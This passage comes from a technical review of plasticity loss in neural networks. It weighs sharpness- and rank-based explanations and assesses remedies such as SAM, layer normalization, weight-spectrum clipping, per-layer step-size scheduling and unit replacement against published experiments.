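Here L is the loss and V is the variance of the mini-batch gradient. The second factor is the same ratio as in the gradient-noise limit. Under a smoothness assumption, and with a suitable step size, they prove that the relative fall in loss after one step is at least OR/(4β), where β bounds how quickly the gradient can change. High curvature therefore weakens the guarantee, although it is not part of the indicator.

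The high scores after one step are expected, because the relative fall in loss for a very short step along the full gradient is η‖g‖²/L, so the indicator is nearly the same quantity it is used to predict. Its accuracy after 100 steps is more informative. But the indicator only shows that a network's gradient has become weak or noisy, while sharpness and rank are attempts to explain why.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

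Sharpness can rise while the number of curved directions falls, because the outlier eigenvalues and the bulk of the spectrum can change independently. The 99% effective rank also depends on the ratio between them, so it can fall when only the largest eigenvalue grows.

For example, suppose a quadratic loss has one eigenvalue of 10 and ten eigenvalues of 1, and gradient descent uses a step size of 0.1. The next table lists four changes to this spectrum. Its last two columns give the error left in each of the ten bulk directions after 100 steps, first with the original step size and then with the step size reset to 1 divided by the sharpness.

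| Spectrum | Sharpness | 99% effective rank | Bulk error left, step size 0.1 | Bulk error left, step size reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: one at 10, ten at 1 | 10 | 11 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Outlier grows: one at 1,000, ten at 1 | 1,000 | 1 | The run diverges | 90% |
| Bulk shrinks: one at 10, ten at 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Both change: one at 100, ten at 0.1 | 100 | 1 | The run diverges | 90% |
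| Everything shrinks: one at 0.01, ten at 0.001 | 0.01 | 11 | 99% | 0.003% |

In the three middle rows, the effective rank is 1 and learning in the bulk directions is equally slow once the step size suits the surface. A researcher cannot tell from the rank alone whether the outlier has grown or the bulk has shrunk, and would miss the third row by measuring only the sharpness. The cause matters at the original step size, because an outlier that has grown makes training unstable, while a bulk that has shrunk makes it slow but smooth.

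In the last row, the network barely learns with its original step size, yet both standard indicators look healthy because a relative measure ignores the overall scale. A network trained by plain gradient descent could fail this way. This explanation is less likely for the failed network with high Hessian rank, because Adam largely compensates for gradients that shrink together.

The overall scale does matter with an absolute threshold such as ε, which also connects the two accounts. If the step size can be no larger than 1/S, where S is the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue), the threshold for a fast direction is at least about −ln(γ)S/K. With K = 1,000 steps and γ = 0.01, a direction needs a curvature of at least 0.46% of the sharpness. If the sharpness rises tenfold, so does this threshold, and directions whose curvature hasn't changed can become too slow to learn within the step budget.

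The published measurements do not settle whether growing outliers or a shrinking bulk is more common. Lyle and colleagues found that the outliers grew faster under gradient descent than under a random walk. That growth alone would have lowered the effective rank if the bulk stayed the same, but they do not report a rank for either copy. The relative measure of Lewandowski and colleagues cannot distinguish the two changes. The ImageNet spectra in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* are the best evidence that the bulk itself shrinks, because the researchers counted eigenvalues above a fixed threshold. *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* argues that falling rank usually accompanies a concentration of curvature in a few outliers, which also makes sharpness more volatile.

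*SingularClip* examines the weight matrices instead. Their singular values become increasingly uneven during training, which weakens gradients in some directions as they pass back through the network. In one experiment, the researchers built this unevenness into new networks while keeping the overall size of the weights constant. The fewer large singular values a network started with, the more steps it needed to fit a set of MNIST images. This experiment manipulates a spectrum directly, which the Hessian studies do not, but changing the weights in this way alters much more than curvature. The paper also reports that capping only the largest singular value does not prevent the problem, because the small ones can keep shrinking.

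Changing the step size at the start of a new task would help show which explanation applies to a given network. Smaller steps should make the loss fall more steadily if an outlier has grown too sharp, but should only slow learning further if the bulk has shrunk while sharpness has stayed the same.

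## Attempts to preserve plasticity by controlling curvature

If high curvature makes networks lose plasticity, a method that lowers it should help them keep learning. A convincing test has to measure both curvature and learning, because a method may improve learning for some other reason, or fail because it never changed the curvature. Few studies report both.

### Changes to the network and its weights

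Lyle and colleagues tried several remedies on their small decision problems, using a fully connected network, a convolutional network, an 18-layer image classifier and a small vision transformer. They did not test every remedy on every architecture. After a million training steps, they compared each network's loss on new targets with the loss it had reached on such targets at the start.

| Remedy | What it changes | Effect on plasticity |
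|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Rescales each layer's signals to mean 0 and variance 1, separately for every input | Improved |
| Last-layer reset | Gives the output layer fresh random weights at each update of the target network | Improved |
| Categorical outputs | Replaces each predicted number with probabilities over a fixed set of values | Improved |
| Weight decay | Penalizes large weights | No improvement |
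| Shrink-and-perturb | Shrinks all weights and adds those of a fresh random network | No improvement |

Layer normalization is the only one of these whose effect on sharpness they report. It kept sharpness level in convolutional networks trained by regression, whereas sharpness rose without it. The difference was larger when the network's outputs were larger. This matches the sharpness account's prediction, but the text gives no values for the plots, which cover only one of the four designs.

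The effect makes sense because, as Kosson and colleagues explain, normalization can make a network less sensitive to its weights as they grow. If the weights that feed into a normalized layer double, the gradient with respect to them halves and the curvature falls to a quarter. But weight growth also slows learning, so a normalized network can have a flat loss surface and still learn slowly. After the doubling, a plain gradient step is half as long and acts on weights twice as large, so the relative change is a quarter of what it was. *SingularClip* lists this decay of the effective step size as a separate cause of plasticity loss.

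Categorical outputs change the loss itself. A target of 2.3 becomes a probability of 0.7 on the value 2 and 0.3 on the value 3, and the network trains with cross-entropy. The error signal at the output is the difference between two lists of probabilities, so its length cannot exceed about 1.41. With squared loss, the signal grows in proportion to the error, without limit. Smaller error signals could help a network cope with changing targets even if its outputs stayed just as sensitive to the parameters. Categorical outputs also made the learned behavior less stable in several cases and needed very different optimizer settings.

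Resetting the last layer makes the output weights small again, which should lower sharpness if sharpness usually rises and falls with their size, as Li and colleagues found. Lyle and colleagues do not report whether sharpness fell after a reset.

The two failures are weak evidence about curvature. The weight-decay coefficient was only 0.00001. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.001, this would shrink an otherwise unused weight by 1% or 2% over a million steps. Shrink-and-perturb also shrinks the network's output. In a three-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by 0.8 multiplies the output by 0.51. A classifier still picks the same class, but a network that predicts rewards now predicts about half the right amount. Methods that perturbed the weights also often interfered with the main task, and Lyle and colleagues did not tune each method extensively.

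### Layer normalization on 57 Atari games

Lyle and colleagues then added layer normalization after every hidden layer of a standard Q-learning agent and trained it on 57 Atari games, with three seeds per game and 200 million frames per run. They changed nothing else, not even the step size. Scores improved across the benchmark.

They write that the evidence does not definitively attribute this improvement to plasticity. For the Atari agents, they report scores, gradient similarities and Hessian spectra, but they don't test how well copies of the agents could learn new targets. The Hessian spectra showed no obvious relation to performance. Layer normalization also makes networks less sensitive to the choice of optimizer settings, which could raise scores from the first frame onward, before the agents have lost any plasticity. The Atari result shows that layer normalization is useful, but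 it doesn't test whether lower sharpness is the reason.

### How sharpness-aware training works

Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, targets curvature more directly. Instead of the loss at the current parameters, it tries to minimize the highest loss within a distance ρ of them:

L_SAM(θ) = max L(θ + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

From a minimum, the loss rises fastest along the sharpest direction. A step of length ρ in that direction raises it by about ½ρ²S, where S is the sharpness. With ρ = 0.1 and S = 20, the highest loss within that distance is about 0.1 above the minimum. A flatter minimum with the same loss therefore has a lower L_SAM.

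Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so SAM approximates it. As *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) describes the procedure, each update first takes a step uphill and then uses the gradient at the perturbed point to go down:

ε = ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ε)

The second gradient roughly doubles the computation. For small ρ, this gradient is approximately the ordinary gradient plus ρH∇L/‖∇L‖, where H is the Hessian. The extra term is the gradient of ρ‖∇L‖, so SAM approximately adds a penalty on the gradient's norm to the loss. Another method, the gradient norm penalty, adds this kind of penalty explicitly.

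The two-weight network, whose output is ab, shows how SAM flattens the surface. Gradient flow keeps C = a² − b² constant, so a network that has settled at a solution with C = 3 and a target of 1 stays at a sharpness of 3.61. SAM with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1 keeps changing the weights, because its uphill step always creates an error to correct. In about 250 steps, C halves and the sharpness at the solution falls to 2.5. This also makes the surface somewhat flatter for a new target. If the target then changed to −1, the sharpness at the switch would be 4.34 instead of 5.16.

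### The null result

Koster and Kukla tested both methods against plain stochastic gradient descent on MNIST, using small ReLU networks. One series had 100 tasks, each with a new arrangement of the pixels. The other had 45 tasks, one for each pair of digits. They ran every setting ten times and report the average change in test accuracy per task, here in percentage points:

| Method | Step size | Rearranged pixels | Digit pairs |
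|---|---|---|---|
| Plain descent | 0.01 | −0.032 | −0.042 |
| Plain descent | 0.001 | +0.036 | −0.027 |
| SAM | 0.01 | −0.42 | −0.61 |
| SAM | 0.001 | −0.046 | −0.048 |
| Gradient norm penalty | 0.01 | −0.062 | −0.012 |
| Gradient norm penalty | 0.001 | +0.005 | −0.032 |

Koster and Kukla conclude that these methods do not reduce plasticity loss and may make it worse. But the plain networks had hardly any plasticity loss to reduce, so the methods could not have shown much benefit. If the averages are measured from one task to the next, plain descent lost about 3 points over 100 rearrangements with the larger step size and gained almost 4 with the smaller one. In the second series, each digit appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so earlier training probably helps with later tasks.

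SAM's decline at a step size of 0.01, the one large effect, may come from a penalty on the size of the weights rather than from SAM's treatment of sharpness. Koster and Kukla's formula for SAM includes such a penalty, with coefficient λ. They report a λ of 0.1 but do not give ρ, the distance that determines how strongly SAM flattens the surface. Taken literally, their description means that the SAM networks had a strong weight penalty that the plain networks lacked.

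They do not report sharpness either, so SAM may not have lowered it. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that SAM often ended at minima that were sharper by several measures, although none of these was the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

Even if sharpness did fall, the improvement may have been specific to the old task. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025) distinguishes between lowering sharpness by changing the function the network computes and lowering it by changing only the statistics of the network's raw output scores. With cross-entropy, larger scores reduce curvature only by making predictions more confident, and the curvature returns when the network has to learn new labels. On a language model, SAM's validation loss was typically worse than that of the standard optimizer AdamW throughout training, which the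 researchers suspect was because SAM relied too little on changing the function.

Rearranging the pixels creates a further difficulty, because flattening the surface for one set of images need not flatten it for new ones.

Sharpness may also not be the cause of plasticity loss, as Koster and Kukla mention. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because there was little plasticity loss to prevent and they did not check that the treatment worked.

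### Sharpness-aware training with new images and new labels

Koster and Kukla believed that they were the first to apply such methods to continual learning, but Lee, Cho and colleagues (2023) had already run a better test in *PLASTIC*. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in two ways. In the first, they added new images to the earlier ones in 100 batches. In the second, they kept the same images but changed the class labels 100 times, so that all cats might move from class 3 to class 4. Each stage lasted 500 updates. They tuned the step size and weight decay for every method and ran 30 seeds.

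SAM and layer normalization helped considerably with new images but only marginally with changed labels. Two remedies that keep gradients flowing, periodically resetting the last layers and using concatenated ReLU, showed the opposite pattern. Concatenated ReLU passes on both the positive and the negative part of each signal, so no unit becomes completely inactive.

This fits poorly with the claim Lyle and colleagues drew from the random-walk experiment. Their probe loss measured curvature for new targets on familiar images, which is closer to the changed-label test. If sharpness were the main obstacle there, SAM should have helped most with changed labels. The match is imperfect, because the changed-label test gave every image in a class the same new label, so a network could solve each task by rearranging its output layer, whereas the probe targets were arbitrary. The problem that SAM eased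 with new images also resembles the failure Ash and Adams found in pre-trained classifiers, which fitted all the data but did worse on unseen images.

Lee and colleagues also tested the remedies on 26 Atari games, with only 100,000 interactions per game and ten seeds. On their scale, random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, and the figures are averages over the middle half of the results:

| Agent | Without SAM | With SAM |
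|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.258 | 0.325 |
| With layer normalization | 0.259 | 0.341 |
| With concatenated ReLU | 0.256 | 0.372 |
| With last-layer resets | 0.343 | 0.411 |

SAM improved the score in every row, and all four remedies together reached 0.421. Both SAM and layer normalization led to a flatter surface, as measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalue, but layer normalization on its own left the score unchanged. On 11 simulated control tasks, layer normalization helped more than SAM, with an average score of 213 for the standard agent, 278 with SAM and 412 with layer normalization.

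Lower sharpness was therefore not enough to improve learning on Atari. It may still help, since SAM lowered sharpness and raised scores. But SAM has other effects, and higher scores after so few interactions may reflect better generalization from limited data. Sharpness was also measured on the training loss, not on the loss for new tasks.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a later paper on language models, is about how well models keep what they have learned. This is different from plasticity, because a model can forget less without being any better at learning new things.

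### Keeping the initial distribution of weights

Other remedies aim to preserve many directions of curvature instead of lowering the steepest one. Lewandowski and colleagues reasoned that a fresh network has enough of these directions, so they penalize departures from the initial distribution of weights. For each layer, they sort the current weights and the initial weights by size and add up the squared differences:

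W = Σᵢ (θ₍ᵢ₎ − θ₍ᵢ₎⁰)²

Here θ₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest current weight and θ₍ᵢ₎⁰ the i-th smallest initial one. They call this the Wasserstein regularizer, after a standard distance between distributions. An older penalty, regenerative regularization, compares each weight with its own initial value. If three weights start at −1, 0 and 2 and end at 2, −1 and 0, the older penalty is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14, while the Wasserstein penalty is zero because the set of values hasn't changed. The weights can therefore move far from their initial values without penalty, as long as their distribution stays the same.

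Both penalties preserved plasticity and kept the approximate Hessian rank high on four tasks: MNIST with rearranged pixels, MNIST with random labels, CIFAR-10 with random labels, and pairs of ImageNet classes. Their errors were similar on the MNIST tasks, and the Wasserstein penalty had the lowest error on the other two. It was also less sensitive to the chosen strength. In an 18-layer classifier, regularization prevented the decline but kept the error slightly above the unregularized network's lowest error.

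Curvature and learning thus improved together, but the penalty does not act on curvature directly. A 2 × 2 weight matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere passes on both dimensions of its input. If the two ones move into the same row, one dimension is lost, but the penalty stays at zero because the matrix still has two ones and two zeros. The penalty may work mainly by stopping weights from growing, which could preserve both rank and plasticity without the rank causing the plasticity.

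### Rewarding high-rank features

*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* proposes L2-ER, a remedy based on an approximation to the Hessian. For each layer, the approximation combines two smaller matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary across examples and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary. Its rank is the product of their ranks. If the inputs vary in 10 directions and the gradients in 5, the layer has 50 directions of curvature, and doubling the number of input directions gives 100.

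The method therefore adds two terms to the training loss:

L(θ) + λ‖θ‖² − β · (effective rank of the layers' inputs)

The last term rewards networks whose features vary in many directions. The weight penalty is there because the approximation leaves out the part of the Hessian that depends on the errors.

The researchers compared L2-ER with its two components and several rivals on the four series of tasks where they had measured spectral collapse:

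| Method | Rearranged MNIST | ImageNet pairs | Growing CIFAR-100 | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Rank term alone | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Weight penalty alone | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Layer normalization with weight penalty | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Spectral regularization | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Continual backpropagation | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |
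| L2-ER | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

L2-ER was the only method that succeeded in all four series. Spectral regularization, which holds the largest singular value of each weight matrix near 1, took about twice as long to train. But L2-ER's term for preserving directions of curvature failed in every series when used alone, whereas its other component, an ordinary weight penalty, succeeded in three. The combination succeeded where both components failed only on the ImageNet pairs. That result supports the idea that rank matters once the weights are controlled. In the other three series, the weight penalty could account for most of the success.

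L2-ER also improved accuracy on the early MNIST tasks, before standard training would normally have lost plasticity. So at least part of its benefit there does not come from preventing a decline.

### Clipping the singular values of weight matrices

*SingularClip* changes the weight matrices directly. At regular intervals, it computes each matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches signals in different directions, and moves any that fall outside the range from 1/c to c to the nearest limit. With c = 2, singular values of 6, 1 and 0.001 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the ratio between the largest and smallest falls from 6,000 to 4. The result is the closest matrix to the original with all its singular values in that range, so the network keeps more of what it has learned than it would after a reset.

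The researchers tested SingularClip on rearranged MNIST pixels, random labels for three image datasets and pairs of ImageNet classes, with 30 runs each. They measured the average training accuracy during each task, so both fast learning and a good final fit raised the score. SingularClip outperformed six alternatives, including full resets, shrink-and-perturb and spectral regularization. Resets did worst where tasks were too short for a fresh network to learn, such as random CIFAR-10 labels, where each task lasted only 40 steps.

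The paper attributes the loss of plasticity to a growing imbalance between large and small singular values, but its test of one-sided clipping complicates this explanation. Raising only the small values worked no better than doing nothing, whatever the value of c. Lowering only the large values helped a lot, though less than clipping both. The researchers argue that without an upper limit the weights grow and the effective step size decays, which hides any benefit from raising the small values. That is plausible for their normalized networks, but most of the benefit still seems to come from controlling large weights, as it does for L2-ER.

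Clipping can also hurt performance. In simulated control tasks with one gradient step per interaction, the plain agent beat both periodic clipping and periodic resets, and in a sweep over c, results kept improving as the clipping became weaker. With more gradient steps per interaction, plasticity loss became more common and both interventions compared more favorably with the plain agent. Clipping did better than resets at every ratio of gradient steps to interactions. BRO, a stronger agent, learned faster for the first 800,000 interactions when clipping replaced its resets.

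These experiments show that controlling the weights' spectrum preserves plasticity. None of them tracked the Hessian, so they don't establish whether it does so through the curvature of the loss.

### Adjusting the step size in each layer

A different kind of test is to leave the loss surface alone and change the steps. If a network learns badly because its steps are too long for the surface, shorter steps should restore learning without any change to its weights. *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* tests this with a scheduler that sets a separate step size for every layer. For each layer, it computes a limit:

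α* = B‖g‖² / (σ² + β‖g‖²V)

B is the batch size, g the gradient, σ² the variance of single-example gradients and V the volatility of the sharpness. The researchers set β to 1. If σ² is ten times ‖g‖², raising V from 0 to 10 halves the limit, α*. At regular intervals, the scheduler lowers the step size of any layer whose effective step exceeds a value just below α*. Early in training, it can also raise the step size of a layer that is far below the limit.

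On 40 sets of random MNIST labels, the scheduler helped networks with three set-ups. With a penalty on large weights, accuracy fell to chance under ordinary Adam but kept improving under the scheduler. With the Wasserstein penalty, the scheduler prevented a mild decline. With concatenated ReLU, ordinary training stayed near chance from the first task, with or without a reset at every task. If the resets restored fresh parameters, that network failed because its step size was too large from the start, not because it lost plasticity.

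The result with the weight penalty is good evidence for overshooting, because shorter steps prevented the network from failing. The scheduler also kept that network's estimated Hessian rank higher, so the fall in rank may have resulted from oversized steps rather than being the original cause of the failure. The evidence that volatile sharpness is a separate cause is less consistent. With the Wasserstein penalty, a scheduler that used only the volatility signal did worse than no scheduler after the first few tasks. With concatenated ReLU, using either signal alone eventually led to higher accuracy than using both, after a temporary drop.

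Setting a separate step size for each layer also mattered, because the first layer was usually the one that exceeded its limit, and a single scheduler for the whole network slowed the deeper layers unnecessarily. Within each task, the step sizes fell over time, much like hand-set schedules. The main comparison doesn't include a hand-set schedule, so it doesn't show how much the measurements of noise and curvature add.

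### Replacing little-used units

Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues presented in their 2024 study, adds randomness to selected parts of the network. It trains by gradient descent but regularly replaces a few hidden units that contribute little. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, describe how the method ranks them. For a unit with output h and outgoing weights wⱼ, the utility is a running average of

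|h| Σⱼ|wⱼ|

A unit with an average output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.3 has a utility of 1.6. One with an average output of 0.1 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and 0.1 has a utility of 0.03, so it is a better candidate for replacement. The new unit gets random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero.

Lyle and colleagues found that a random walk over all the weights, including those the network depends on, raised sharpness. Replacement also introduces random weights, but it can help because it changes only units that hardly affect the output. A unit's utility is the total amount it adds to the next layer's inputs, so removing the unit with a utility of 0.03 changes those inputs by only 0.03 in total on average. The new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so it adds nothing at first.

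A random walk also keeps enlarging the weights, whereas the replacement method redraws a unit's incoming weights with their initial variance, however often it replaces the unit. Gradient descent continues to train the network between replacements, but nothing corrects the random-walk copy.

Replacing an inactive unit can also restore curvature in some directions. In an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 units, each unit in the second hidden layer has 512 incoming and 10 outgoing weights. If a unit outputs zero for every image, small changes to any of these 522 weights have no effect, so the loss is flat in those directions. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero and receive gradients as soon as the unit responds to some images. Its incoming weights receive gradients once the outgoing weights are no longer zero. A random walk could also revive the unit, but it would disturb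 all the useful units too.

Robine and colleagues tracked how often units were active while networks learned a long series of ImageNet pairs. Under standard training, most units became inactive and accuracy fell. Continual backpropagation largely prevented this, but at first many units were active for almost every image, which makes a ReLU unit behave like a linear one. After about 500 tasks, their activity became more varied and accuracy improved. Shrink-and-perturb also raised accuracy substantially, unlike in the reward-prediction tests by Lyle and colleagues. This difference is consistent with the idea that shrinking the outputs matters less for a classifier.

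It matters which units are replaced. ReDo, which resets units with low activity regardless of their outgoing weights, did worse than the other remedies on the ImageNet pairs and worse than standard training on CIFAR-100 with a growing number of classes. On the CIFAR-100 task, continual backpropagation roughly matched networks retrained from scratch, over 15 runs. This conflicts with *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, which counts continual backpropagation as a failure on the same kind of task, over five runs. Differences in tuning may explain the disagreement.

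Preserving plasticity may not require randomness. Robine and colleagues propose shifting each unit's activation threshold to keep the unit active for a moderate share of inputs, without redrawing any weights. This method matched or exceeded the reset-based methods in both series, and it improved an Atari agent that already used layer normalization. They did not measure the Hessian, so their results link plasticity to the activity of units and not directly to curvature.
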